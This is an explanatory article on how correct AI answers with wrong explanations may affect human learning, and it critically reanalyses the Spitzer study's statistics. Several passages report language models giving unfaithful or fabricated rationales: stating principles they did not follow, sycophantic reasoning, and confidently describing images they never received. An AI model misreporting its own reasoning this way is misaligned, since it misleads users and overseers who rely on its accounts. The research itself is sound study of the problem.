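# The misinformation effect of incorrect AI explanations on human reasoning

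## How can a right answer come with a wrong explanation, and why might that matter?

The misinformation effect of incorrect AI explanations is a proposed harm to people who receive a right answer from an artificial intelligence (AI) system with a wrong reason for it. They may absorb the wrong reason and understand the subject less well when they no longer have the AI's help. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) took the name from the psychology of memory and looked for the effect in an experiment where 160 people sorted photographs of buildings by architectural style. The question belongs to explainable AI (XAI), a field that develops ways to show people why an AI system gave its answer.

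An AI system might correctly classify a photographed building as Art Nouveau but explain that angular lines and a stepped outline are typical of the style. Art Nouveau actually has curved, plant-like, asymmetrical lines. Art Deco is the style that favours angular vertical lines that climb in steps, according to the descriptions in the study's preprint, Spitzer (2024). Someone who knows both styles would notice the error, but a student revising for an art history exam probably would not.

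The label the student received is the advice, which is the answer or classification the AI gives. The remark about lines and steps is the explanation, which is the reasons or highlighted evidence shown with the advice. Either can be right or wrong, which makes four combinations. The table uses the same Art Nouveau building for all four. An explanation counts as right if it properly justifies the AI's label, whatever the building's true style. Spitzer and colleagues took this convention from earlier experiments.

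| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice** | "Art Nouveau", because of the curved, plant-like lines | "Art Nouveau", because of the angular lines and steps |
| **Wrong advice** | "Art Deco", because of the angular lines and steps | "Art Deco", because of the curved, plant-like lines |

The misinformation effect concerns right advice with a wrong explanation, a combination that researchers had paid little attention to. When Spitzer and colleagues sorted earlier work by whether the advice and the explanation were each right or wrong, they found three papers on this combination, ten on right advice with a right explanation, and eleven on wrong advice with a right explanation.

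### Three ways for an explanation to fail

The table counts "Art Deco, because of the angular lines and steps" as a right explanation even if the building has no steps. Spitzer and colleagues therefore distinguish three properties of an explanation. It is coherent if it fits the AI's answer. It is factually correct if it is true of the subject, which here means that the features it names are marks of the building's real style. It is pertinent if it refers to things that are present in the case.

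The student's explanation fails on coherence, because angular lines and steps point to Art Deco and the label is Art Nouveau. It also fails on factual correctness, because those features do not characterise the building's actual style. Pertinence depends on the photograph. If the façade has tall window bars and a stepped gable, a student who checks will find them and the explanation will look sound, but if the roofline is one smooth curve, anybody can catch the mistake. The wrong explanations in the Spitzer study cited only features visible in the picture, so a glance at it did not reveal the error.

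When the AI's advice is right, an explanation that lacks coherence or factual correctness usually lacks both, because the AI's label is the true style. But an explanation can also be coherent and false. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues used a word puzzle where the solver must discard one word from a list. The right choice is "flowers", because all the other words are names of flowers. The AI picked "flowers" but gave the false reason that the other words were colours, which would justify the choice if it were true.

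Coherence is also harder to judge than it sounds. A reader has to know what Art Nouveau looks like to see that an explanation's steps don't fit that label, and someone with that knowledge would hardly need the AI to identify the style.

### Faithfulness is a different matter

Unlike these properties, faithfulness depends on how the AI arrived at its answer. It is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove that answer, whether or not the explanation is true of the world. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "correctness" to mean faithfulness, as many XAI researchers do, so a "correct" explanation in that literature can be false about buildings or diseases. They also point out that users have no way to verify faithfulness.

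An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached its answer and still be wrong about the subject. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón et al., 2026) mentions pneumonia classifiers that relied on image features specific to a hospital. The explanation "Pneumonia, because the scan looks like one from hospital A" would accurately describe such a classifier's computation but give a false account of how to recognise pneumonia.

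An explanation can also be true but unfaithful, meaning that it does not describe how the AI reached its answer. Suppose an AI identifies a famous house because its training data contained captioned photographs of it, and then writes that the curved ironwork marks the house as Art Nouveau. The statement is true, but the ironwork played no part in the answer. This explanation would mislead an engineer trying to find out how the system works, though it would teach a student something correct. Truth therefore matters more directly to learners than faithfulness does. Still, an unfaithful explanation lacks one safeguard against error, because its reasons did not come from the process that got the answer right.

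### Why language models produce such mismatches

In many older XAI systems, one component produced the advice and a second, often simpler, model produced the explanation. Cabitza and colleagues note that the two could disagree. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes both. It generates the explanation piece by piece as a continuation of the preceding text, which includes the answer if the answer came first. Nothing in this process checks the explanation against the computation that selected the answer, so a mismatch is still possible.

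*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on these self-explanations, says they are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection and that models may offer coherent but misleading rationales because of hallucination, bias or sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. This can happen even when a model is able to spot the errors. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) evaluated 24 models on formal logic and found that models often wrote proofs with faulty steps that they could reject when shown those steps in isolation.

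It would be too strong to conclude that the stated reasons are empty. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar questions about health, business and ethics. Five other AI models saw a model's answer to the first question of a pair and had to predict its answer to the second, once without its explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

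(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the share of correct predictions from 70% to 79%, for example, it closes 9 of the 30 missing percentage points and scores 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. The models' own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers, so a model's explanations do contain some information about its actual criteria.

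But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women. It cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

### How often the answer is right and the reasons are wrong

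Mayne and colleagues measured faithfulness for right and wrong answers alike, so their rates do not show how often a right answer comes with false reasons. The Spitzer study does not show this either, because the researchers explicitly asked GPT-4o for misleading explanations.

*Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct count. GPT-4o looked for heart attacks in electrocardiograms and explained its conclusions. Two experienced clinicians then reviewed 40 of the explanations, half of them for right answers. They judged only two fully correct, so at least 18 of the 20 right answers came with explanations that were partly or wholly wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12 of 37 explanations were fully correct, so the same was true of at least 8 of 20 right answers. These figures are alarming, but both models were bad at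 the task. GPT-4o was right 66% of the time on a collection where answering "no heart attack" every time would have scored 74%. Many of its right answers were presumably lucky guesses, which there is no reason to expect would come with good explanations.

Small models show the same pattern on easier material. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the right answers that three open models from 2023 and 2024 gave to school mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. AI judges scored the reasoning and could count it as flawed for a partial slip. In Advani's illustration, a model working out 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then gives the product as 12 instead of 16. The two mistakes cancel out, so the answer is right.

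The most striking evidence from larger and newer systems concerns pertinence. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about images without providing the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. On six standard tests, four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images, largely because the wording of the questions contains so many clues to the answers. When a model supports such a right answer by describing the image, the description can be neither pertinent nor faithful, because there was no image. Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and ones that the models wrote when given the image.

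An ordinary user is in that position only when an upload fails, so the 60% doesn't estimate everyday error. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training recipe that cut the rate of answers based on missing or unrelated images from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models, though it also led to some refusals to answer about perfectly good images. These measurements show that the mismatch occurs without anybody asking for it. They don't give a single rate for current models, and the rate clearly varies widely with the task.

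### Errors that learners can hardly notice

Whether a wrong explanation does harm depends partly on whether the reader notices the error. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, checked 2,389 pieces of feedback that an early version of GPT-4 wrote for 70 students on a mock statistics exam in Munich. Although the model had the instructors' solutions, 167 pieces (7%) contained an error. Of these, 137 went to students who had answered incorrectly and presumably needed the feedback most.

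Some errors were easy to spot. Students who wrote 0.3021 euros were told that they were wrong and that the answer was 30 cents. Herklotz and colleagues worried more about errors they call hardly identifiable, where a fluent text explains a concept incorrectly. In 30 cases, the feedback treated a yes-or-no variable for whether there were children in the household as the number of children. In 14 others, it gave the right formula for the chi-squared statistic but then explained a different method of calculating it. Both methods are valid, so nothing in the feedback was false, but a first-term student could easily think the explanation described the formula.

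In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of respondents rated the feedback as rather or very useful. Herklotz and colleagues did not test what the students had learned from the faulty feedback. They assume that such errors "silently" plant wrong concepts.

### What a wrong reason might do to a person

Research on how people use AI has mostly dealt with two mistakes: over-reliance, which is following wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. If the advice is always right, over-reliance cannot occur, and a wrong explanation can lower a person's score only by leading them to give up a correct answer. A student who accepts "Art Nouveau" and believes the incorrect remark about steps makes neither mistake. The student's answers are all correct while the AI is there, so any damage would show up later, when the student works without it.

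Wrong explanations might later harm people's procedural knowledge, the ability to do a task, as opposed to their declarative knowledge, which is knowing facts about it. Spitzer and colleagues measured procedural knowledge by how accurately people classified buildings without AI help. They also had people describe the architectural styles in their own words. They expected harm because of the misinformation effect in memory research, in which misleading information received after an event distorts a person's memory of it.

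The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus established the misinformation effect in the 1970s. In a 1978 paper, *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed students slides of a traffic accident in which a red car stopped at either a stop sign or a yield sign. A questionnaire then asked whether another car had passed while the red one was stopped at the sign, and for half the students the question named the wrong sign. When the students later had to pick out the slide they had seen, 75% of those whose question had named the right sign chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the wrong one.

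The closest parallel with AI explanations is how the false information is introduced. The students were thinking about whether a car had passed, and the question mentioned the wrong sign only as a detail. A wrong explanation is similarly easy to miss when it follows a right answer from a source that has just proved reliable. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which misinformation continued to influence people after it was corrected.

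In other respects the analogy is loose. The misleading question interfered with a memory that Loftus's students already had, whereas someone who has never heard of Art Nouveau has little to distort, so the wrong explanation would fill a gap. Recognising a slide is also not a skill, as telling styles apart is. Most importantly, the person with the AI keeps receiving right labels. A dozen correctly labelled photographs are decent training material whatever the text underneath says, and people may learn to tell the styles apart by eye while picking up a false account of how they do it. Their procedural knowledge could then rise while their ability to explain the styles falls, which can't be predicted from Loftus's results.

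## How did the Spitzer study test this, and what happened while people had the AI?

Philipp Spitzer, Joshua Holstein and Gerhard Satzger of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology ran the experiment with Katelyn Morrison and Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University and Niklas Kühl of the University of Bayreuth. Before collecting data, they registered their hypotheses, planned analyses and exclusion rules on the website AsPredicted, which makes it harder to adjust a prediction once the results are in. They predicted that incorrect explanations for correct advice would have three effects:

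- lower procedural knowledge
- impaired reasoning, meaning a poorer grasp of what distinguishes the styles
- lower "human–AI team performance", which is people's accuracy while they have the AI

Accuracy during AI use bears only on the prediction about team performance. The other two concern what people could do and explain afterwards.

### The procedure

On 12 August 2024, Spitzer and colleagues recruited 186 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants had to be fluent in English and have a perfect completion record in earlier studies, but did not need to know anything about architecture. They earned £2.25 plus 4 pence for every building they classified correctly, up to a total of £3.21. After excluding people who failed to finish, spent more than 30 minutes on the main task or obviously clicked through, the researchers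 had 160 participants, 40 in each of four groups. The whole session took about 15 minutes on average.

Participants first read short, correct descriptions of Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture. The Georgian description mentioned strict symmetry, doors with fanlights, and brick, stone and wood. Architecture researchers had helped the team choose these styles because they share features and are not easy to tell apart.

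Participants then classified 24 photographs: six in the pre-test, twelve in the main task and six in the post-test. Each stage drew on its own pool of photographs and showed every style equally often, so a person who guessed at random would get a third of the answers right. Nobody had help in the pre-test or post-test. In the main task, the help depended on the group to which the researchers had randomly assigned the participant:

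- The control group had no AI.
- The answer-only group saw the AI's classification.
- The correct-explanation group saw the classification and a correct explanation.
- The incorrect-explanation group saw the classification and an incorrect explanation.

During the main task, participants could also press a button to reopen the descriptions of the styles and check the AI's output against them. This gave people with incorrect explanations easy access to accurate information, which many chatbot users lack. The published results do not include how often participants used the button. After the post-test, participants described each style in their own words and answered questions on topics including their trust in the AI and how demanding they found the task.

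### How the researchers produced wrong explanations

Spitzer and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to write both the correct and the incorrect explanations. For the correct ones, they asked the model to help a human classify the building and to explain its decision in two or three sentences. For the incorrect ones, they told the model, in a prompt published with the preprint, that "we want to investigate how false explanations can mislead users". They instructed it to classify the building, then write an explanation that did not match the classification but used actual elements of the image.

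The researchers compared the classifications with the known styles to make sure the advice was always right. They also checked that the correct explanations named only features of the right style, and that the incorrect ones included features of the other styles.

One published example suggests that the incorrect explanations were partly correct. The AI labels a building as Georgian and cites its strong vertical lines and geometric forms, which fit the Art Deco description much better. But it also cites the symmetrically arranged windows and simple brickwork. The description of Georgian architecture that participants had read included both symmetry and brick, so half of the explanation is a fair reason for the label. A single example doesn't show how common such mixtures were. If they were common, the experiment compared good explanations with partly correct ones, and entirely false explanations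 might have done more harm.

### Accuracy with the AI

Each group gave 480 answers in the main task (40 people with 12 photographs each), so the reported percentages convert into numbers of mistakes.

| Group | Accuracy | Mistakes in 480 answers | Mistakes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.83% | 188 | 4.7 |
| Answer only | 87.92% | 58 | 1.5 |
| Answer with correct explanation | 92.50% | 36 | 0.9 |
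| Answer with incorrect explanation | 86.04% | 67 | 1.7 |

The AI helped a great deal, regardless of the explanation that came with its answer. Even people shown incorrect explanations made about three fewer mistakes each than people working alone. This is unsurprising because participants could get every answer right by copying the AI's label.

To test their prediction, Spitzer and colleagues compared the incorrect-explanation group with each of the others. They used one-sided t-tests, which check only whether that group did worse, and corrected for multiple comparisons. The group did significantly worse than the one with correct explanations (corrected p = .021). If the kind of explanation made no difference, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would be unlikely. The correction appears to allow for two comparisons, because the reported value is about double the uncorrected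 .010. Allowing for all three would give about .03, which is still below the usual threshold of .05.

People with incorrect explanations made nine more mistakes in 480 answers than the answer-only group, a gap of 1.9 percentage points that could easily be due to chance (p = .293). The gap shrank to 0.9 points in a regression that controlled for task load, trust, experience with AI and the AI's perceived usability.

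This does not prove that incorrect explanations were harmless compared with no explanation. Dividing the gap by the reported t-value gives its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary between repetitions of the experiment:

1.88 ÷ 0.546 ≈ 3.4 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9 points worse than no explanation to 5 points better. With 40 people per group, the experiment could have missed a considerable harm.

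Spitzer and colleagues consider their prediction of lower team performance supported, and it is if "lower" means lower than with correct explanations. But they also write in their discussion that incorrect explanations reduced performance compared with advice alone, which they call the "dark side" of explanations, and their own test does not support that claim. The answer-only group is the natural baseline for measuring harm because it received the same label without reasons. Performance was 4.6 points above that baseline with correct explanations and 1.9 points below it with incorrect ones. Most of the 6.5-point gap between the two may therefore come from correct explanations helping rather than incorrect ones hurting.

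The groups' pre-test scores add some doubt. Before anyone had seen the AI, the correct-explanation group scored 58.8% and the incorrect-explanation group 52.1%. The differences among the four groups were not significant (p = .498), and random assignment often produces such gaps in small groups. Still, this 6.7-point difference is about as large as the one in the main task. It can't simply be subtracted from the main-task difference, because someone who follows an AI that is always right scores full marks regardless of what they know. But prior knowledge would help people who decided for themselves, and the regression did not adjust for pre-test scores.

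### Every mistake was a rejection of good advice

The AI's advice was always right, so every mistake people made while using it was a rejection of good advice. They made 1.7 mistakes per person with incorrect explanations and 0.9 with correct ones. Any harm during use came from relying on the AI too little.

Spitzer and colleagues counted "detrimental overrides", cases where a participant overrode the AI's correct advice, and found the most in the incorrect-explanation group. In the preprint, they interpreted this as a sign "that participants overrely on the AI", but overriding an AI is the opposite of relying on it. The sentence no longer appears in the journal version.

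Standard definitions leave little room for dispute. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) defines reliance as the proportion of the AI's recommendations that people follow. It points out that the accuracy of people and AI together approaches the AI's own accuracy as reliance approaches 100%. When the AI is always right, the relationship is even simpler:

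accuracy = share of recommendations followed

The incorrect-explanation group's accuracy of 86% therefore means its members gave the same answer as the AI 86% of the time. Relying more on the AI's answers could only have raised their scores. Warning participants to be sceptical of those answers, a natural remedy for over-reliance, would have been bad advice here, because they needed to doubt only the explanations.

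Responses in the Spitzer study can't be classified more finely, because participants saw the advice and the photograph together and gave only one answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses people's answers from before and after they see the advice, so it can identify "incorrect self-reliance", where someone sticks to a wrong answer although the AI's is right. In the Spitzer study, nobody knows what participants would have chosen unaided, or how often they agreed with the AI because they had recognised the style themselves. The control group got 61% right without the AI, so participants' own recognition probably explains much of the agreement.

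The single answer also does not show why people rejected the advice. Some may have noticed that the explanation did not fit the label, concluded that the AI was unreliable and trusted their own mistaken judgement. Others may have believed the explanation. For example, someone who reads that a building has strong vertical lines and geometric forms, then checks the descriptions, will find that these features match Art Deco. If they choose Art Deco over the AI's "Georgian", they have rejected correct advice because they trusted the explanation too much. This is the most charitable reading of the preprint's sentence, though the sentence refers to the AI as a whole. Knowing which wrong styles people chose would help separate the two cases, but the reported results give only totals.

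The trust ratings are also inconclusive. Average trust was 47.1% with incorrect explanations, 48.8% with correct ones and 44.7% with the answer alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations increase trust whether or not they are correct. But the control group, which had no AI to trust, averaged 46.3%, so differences this small probably mean very little.

People also rejected good advice when it came without any explanation, as the answer-only group did 58 times. The published procedure includes no feedback after each answer, so participants could not have known that the AI was always right, and some probably trusted their own judgment of the photograph over an unexplained label. A correct explanation presumably helped by pointing them to a feature they could see in the photograph and find in the descriptions.

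### What the design isolates and what it gives up

Earlier experiments often varied the quality of the advice along with the quality of the explanation, which makes it hard to tell which of them misled people. In this study the advice was always right, and the two explanation groups differed only in the text under the label, apart from chance differences between the groups. Comparing them with the answer-only group separates the effect of that text from the effect of the label, and the control group shows how people do with practice alone.

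Because the AI's advice was always correct, explanations could not help participants notice its errors, which is one of the main reasons for showing them. A participant who never read the explanations and always copied the AI's label would have got every answer right, but the same habit would be dangerous with a system that makes mistakes. The main-task scores therefore measure how much explanations reduced or increased agreement with a perfect adviser, which is narrower than how well people and AI work together.

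The incorrect-explanation group also received twelve bad explanations in a row. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely in practice, where explanations are often partly right, incomplete or ambiguous, and they suggest testing different mixtures. It is unclear whether constant errors make the effect larger or smaller. They give people more chances to absorb a false idea, but also more chances to notice that something is wrong. People might put more trust in a system whose explanations are usually good, and so find its occasional bad one more persuasive. GPT-4o was also prompted to mislead. Errors that a model makes unprompted may be clumsier, or harder to detect because nobody designed them.

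The researchers deliberately used novices because they wanted a task that most people can't do well at first. The participants did have some relevant knowledge, since they scored 52% to 59% on the pre-test, well above the 33% expected from guessing. An architect would probably have ignored the explanations and answered correctly anyway. Wrong AI explanations might influence experts more in a field where they find the cases hard, but this experiment didn't test that.

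These results come from one task, in which people chose among three architectural styles for the building in each photograph. The main part had twelve photographs, and the explanations were text only. People could compare a wrong explanation of a building's style with what they saw in the picture. Someone who asks an AI about a tax rule or a historical event often has no such picture and may have no list of answers to choose from, so they would have to come up with an alternative to reject the advice. People in the Spitzer study may have under-relied on the AI partly because the task always offered two other styles to pick.

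## Did wrong explanations leave people worse off once the AI was gone?

After the main task, participants classified six new photographs without the AI's help. The group that had seen incorrect explanations got 63.33% right. They did better than people who had never used the AI and about as well as people who had seen only its answers. They did worse than people who had seen correct explanations, but the gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and part of it existed before anyone used the AI.

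| Group | Pre-test | Post-test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.17% | 51.25% | −2.92 |
| Answer only | 51.67% | 65.42% | +13.75 |
| Answer with correct explanation | 58.75% | 72.50% | +13.75 |
| Answer with incorrect explanation | 52.08% | 63.33% | +11.25 |

Each group gave 240 answers in the post-test. The incorrect-explanation group got 152 right, compared with 157 for the answer-only group, 174 for the correct-explanation group and 123 for the group without AI.

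Once the AI was gone, the group that had seen wrong explanations gave five fewer correct answers than the answer-only group, the natural baseline for harm. This difference of 2.1 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = .356), and the two groups had started almost level. But the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from wrong explanations being about 13 points worse than the answer alone to 9 points better.

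The incorrect-explanation group scored 12 points higher than the group without AI. Spitzer and colleagues had planned only one-sided tests for lower performance, so their paper reports this result as "no significant difference" (p = .986). A two-sided test on the same figures would give a p-value of about .03 before correction. People without AI also looked at twelve photographs in the main task, but nobody told them what the buildings were, and they did not improve. The AI's correct labels evidently taught people something even when its explanations were wrong.

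### One p-value, two verdicts

The remaining comparison, with correct explanations, showed a gap of 9.17 points. The one-sided test gave p = .043, which would pass the usual .05 threshold if it were the only test. But it was one of three, and each extra test raises the chance of a false positive. The researchers reported a corrected p of .085. As in the main task, they appear to have corrected for only two comparisons. Correcting for all three would give about .13.

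In the January 2025 preprint, Spitzer and colleagues called the difference significant (p = .085) and wrote that it supported their first hypothesis, that incorrect explanations lower procedural knowledge. They may have used a looser threshold, since they starred every p-value below .10 in their regression tables. In the November 2025 journal version, they called the same result a "trend" and concluded that the data did not support the hypothesis. They added that people given incorrect explanations still built up procedural knowledge.

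The rest of the article does not reflect the correction. The journal abstract still lists "impaired procedural knowledge" among the findings, as do the discussion and conclusion, and the advice to designers rests partly on the same claim. Anyone who reads only the abstract will believe that the experiment confirmed a hypothesis that, according to the results section, it did not confirm.

This has already affected how other researchers describe the study. Baer and colleagues, who ran their own experiment on explanation quality, cite it as finding that incorrect explanations left people less able to do the task on their own afterwards.

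### How much of the gap was there at the start?

Much of this gap matches the correct-explanation group's head start in the pre-test:

- post-test gap: 72.50 − 63.33 = 9.17 points
- pre-test gap: 58.75 − 52.08 = 6.67 points
- difference: 9.17 − 6.67 = 2.50 points

The correct-explanation group improved by only 2.5 points more than the incorrect-explanation group, a difference of six answers out of 240, or 0.15 of a photograph per person. In the preprint's appendix, the 95% interval for this difference runs from 17 points worse with incorrect explanations to 12 points better. The interval is wide partly because it allows for all six comparisons among the four groups. For this comparison alone, it would run from about 14 points worse to 9 points better.

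But subtracting the whole head start overcorrects. Someone who does unusually well on six photographs has probably been a little lucky, and that luck won't carry over to the next six. We would therefore expect the correct-explanation group to lose some of its lead even if everyone learned the same amount. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, a paper on the statistics of randomised trials, explains that when groups start unequal by chance, comparing final scores and comparing changes in score err in opposite directions. It recommends analysis of covariance, which uses the data to estimate how much of the head start would persist and subtracts only that amount.

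Spitzer and colleagues did not report such an analysis, but their published test statistics are enough for an approximation. The F-statistics for the pre-test, the post-test and the gains imply how much scores varied and how closely the two tests were related. A person who was 10 points ahead of others in the same group at the pre-test was on average about 4 points ahead at the post-test. On that basis:

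adjusted gap ≈ 9.17 − 0.4 × 6.67 ≈ 6.5 points

The 95% interval around this estimate runs from roughly 16 points worse with incorrect explanations to 3 points better. Most of that range fits the researchers' prediction, but it also includes no difference. At the other extreme, students would get nearly one more photograph in six wrong, which would matter a good deal to them. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether incorrect explanations did lasting harm. Even if the 6.5-point gap is real, it might, as in the main task, come from correct explanations helping rather than incorrect ones hurting.

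Spitzer and colleagues suggest mental effort as a possible reason for the lower score. People with incorrect explanations rated their task load at 33.6%, against 28.3% for people with correct ones, and higher load was associated with lower post-test accuracy (p = .097). Taken at face value, though, this relationship accounts for only about one point of the 9.17-point gap. Participants also rated their load after the post-test, so struggling with the test may have raised their ratings.

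### The fall when the researchers withdrew the AI

Much of the journal article's discussion depends on a second argument that people lost knowledge. Spitzer and colleagues compared each group's accuracy in the main task and the post-test, and found that accuracy fell most in the group given incorrect explanations.

| Group | Main task | Post-test | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.83% | 51.25% | 9.6 |
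| Answer only | 87.92% | 65.42% | 22.5 |
| Answer with correct explanation | 92.50% | 72.50% | 20.0 |
| Answer with incorrect explanation | 86.04% | 63.33% | 22.7 |

They take this as a sign that incorrect explanations harm the "retention and development of procedural knowledge". But main-task accuracy does not measure procedural knowledge when people can copy answers from an AI that is always right. Suppose someone can recognise half of the buildings and copies the AI's label for the rest. That person scores 100% with the AI and 50% without it, despite having forgotten nothing. Someone equally knowledgeable who ignores the AI scores 50% both times. By this measure, the second person has retained more, although both know the same amount.

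When the AI was removed, the incorrect-explanation group's accuracy fell from 86% to 63%. The size of that fall mainly reflects how much the AI had been helping. Comparing the pre-test with the post-test shows how people's own performance changed. Unaided accuracy rose from 52% to 63%, so the group had still learned.

The group without AI fell by 9.6 points too, even though it had no AI support to lose. Its members may have been tired or bored by then, or the post-test photographs may have been harder. If they were harder, the gains from pre-test to post-test understate how much people learned.

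The statistical model does not support the claim that incorrect explanations left people worse off than the answer alone. It estimates how much further accuracy fell in each AI group than in the group without AI, with the same controls as the main-task regression. The extra fall was 13.1 points with incorrect explanations (p = .008), 12.9 with the answer alone (p = .009) and 10.4 with correct explanations (p = .036). These p-values all come from comparisons with people who never had an AI, so they confirm only that losing a perfect adviser reduces accuracy. Incorrect explanations added only 0.2 points to the fall compared with no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues also suggest that correct explanations gave some protection, but the 2.7-point difference between correct and incorrect explanations is about half the 5-point standard error of each estimated extra fall.

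### How people described the styles

The best evidence for a misinformation effect comes from the participants' own descriptions of the three styles. These produced the reasoning score, on which the groups averaged:

- answer only: 62.38%
- answer with correct explanation: 60.00%
- no AI: 57.20%
- answer with incorrect explanation: 54.58%

The incorrect-explanation group scored lowest, significantly below the answer-only group by 7.8 points (95% interval about 1 to 15 points, corrected p = .046). This time the correction covers all three comparisons. The group did not score significantly lower than the correct-explanation group (corrected p = .104) or the group without AI (p = .241).

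One comparison out of three supports the second hypothesis, and it deserves some weight because it best isolates the effect of the wrong text. But the overall pattern is odd. If explanations shape how people understand a subject, correct ones ought to help, yet people who saw them described the styles slightly less well than the answer-only group, who saw labels without explanations. Perhaps the answer-only group happened to include more people who were good at describing styles, in which case its high average would explain the only significant result. This can't be checked because participants wrote descriptions only at the end, with no pre-test for comparison.

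In a regression with the same controls as before, none of the three AI groups differed significantly from the group without AI. Spitzer and colleagues repeatedly say that reasoning fell "below" that of the group without AI, but the 2.6-point difference is well within what chance would produce.

#### What the score measures

A language model graded the descriptions from 0 (completely incorrect or irrelevant) to 5 (completely correct and comprehensive). The researchers averaged the grades over the three styles and converted them to percentages. For the journal version, they also compared the model's grades with those of two human coders and found agreement of .755, where 1 is perfect, which they describe as good. Moderate grading errors would normally make a difference between groups harder to detect rather than create a false one, as long as the model grades every group the same way.

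A bigger concern is that participants could get a high grade by remembering the wording of the descriptions they had read. The prompt gave the grading model a reference text for each style and told it to treat these texts as high-scoring answers. According to the journal version, the texts were descriptions of the architectural styles, like those participants had read.

Some of the sample answers in the preprint's appendix seem to recall the supplied description. One participant wrote that Georgian buildings have fanlights above the doors and use brick, stone and wood, which closely follows the description, and received an average score of 4.33. Another, who received 2.0, wrote that Georgian doors and windows are "fixed at a distance from the wall", which seems to be a hazy memory of the description's remark that the doors sit at least four inches back from the brick face. It is hard to tell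 from either answer whether the participant could recognise a Georgian house.

Echoing the descriptions would not by itself make one group score lower than another, since everyone read the same ones, but it does change what the difference means. If the score largely reflects memory for a text, the incorrect explanations may have interfered with that memory, much as the misleading question interfered with Loftus's students' memory of the road sign. The reasoning result would then resemble the original misinformation effect more closely than any result about procedural knowledge does, and it would be a narrower finding than "impaired reasoning" suggests.

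The score also combines errors with omissions. A participant who has absorbed a false idea, and writes that Art Nouveau has angular lines climbing in steps, gets a low grade, but so does one who writes a single vague sentence. A misinformation effect would produce the first kind of answer, and Spitzer and colleagues did not report how often it occurred. Participants confused or annoyed by the explanations might simply have written less.

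Spitzer and colleagues' claim that their participants resembled Clever Hans is premature. Clever Hans, a horse, seemed to do arithmetic but was really reacting to its questioner's body language, and AI researchers use the name for models that get the right answer for the wrong reason. Showing this in the participants would require identifying individuals who classified buildings correctly but gave false accounts of how they did it, and the published results report only group averages for each measure separately.

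### The case for a real effect

Some evidence still supports the researchers' interpretation. They predicted the direction of the results in advance, and the incorrect-explanation group came last among the three AI groups in the main task, in the post-test and on the reasoning score. The same 40 people supplied all three results, so the pattern could have arisen by chance if they were weaker to begin with. Their pre-test accuracy gives no sign of this, since it was practically the same as the answer-only group's.

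The experiment was also a mild test because participants had access to accurate descriptions and every wrong explanation came with a correct label. The post-test had only six photographs, so one answer changed a person's score by 17 points, which makes small losses hard to detect.

Spitzer and colleagues argue that exposure beyond a 15-minute session could entrench misunderstandings, so the study may underestimate the harm. This is plausible for someone who consults the same unreliable tutor every day. But longer exposure would also bring more correctly labelled examples, and we can't tell from the experiment which effect would be stronger.

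Spitzer and colleagues gave the post-test within the same short session, so the results may not show what people retained. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles*, which deals with physiotherapy and medical education, warns that a test immediately after practice may capture only a temporary change in performance. Researchers who want to measure lasting learning usually wait a few hours or days. The 11-point gain of the incorrect-explanation group might have faded by the next day. The false ideas might also have faded, or they might have outlasted the memory of the photographs.

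## What do other experiments show, and what might protect people?

In other experiments, people also did worse with wrong explanations than with right ones. But most researchers measured performance only while people had the AI's help. The few who tested people afterwards had either paired the wrong explanations with wrong answers or given no explanations at all, so their results provide little evidence about whether wrong explanations alone cause lasting harm.

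### Birds and logic puzzles

Some of the Spitzer team had already run a related experiment on identifying birds, reported in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 136 people, many through birdwatching and conservation groups, and used a short quiz to classify 83 as experts and 53 as novices. Each participant identified twelve birds, first alone and then with the AI's answer and an explanation. The AI was right about six of the birds, and its explanations were correct for half of those six and half of the other six.

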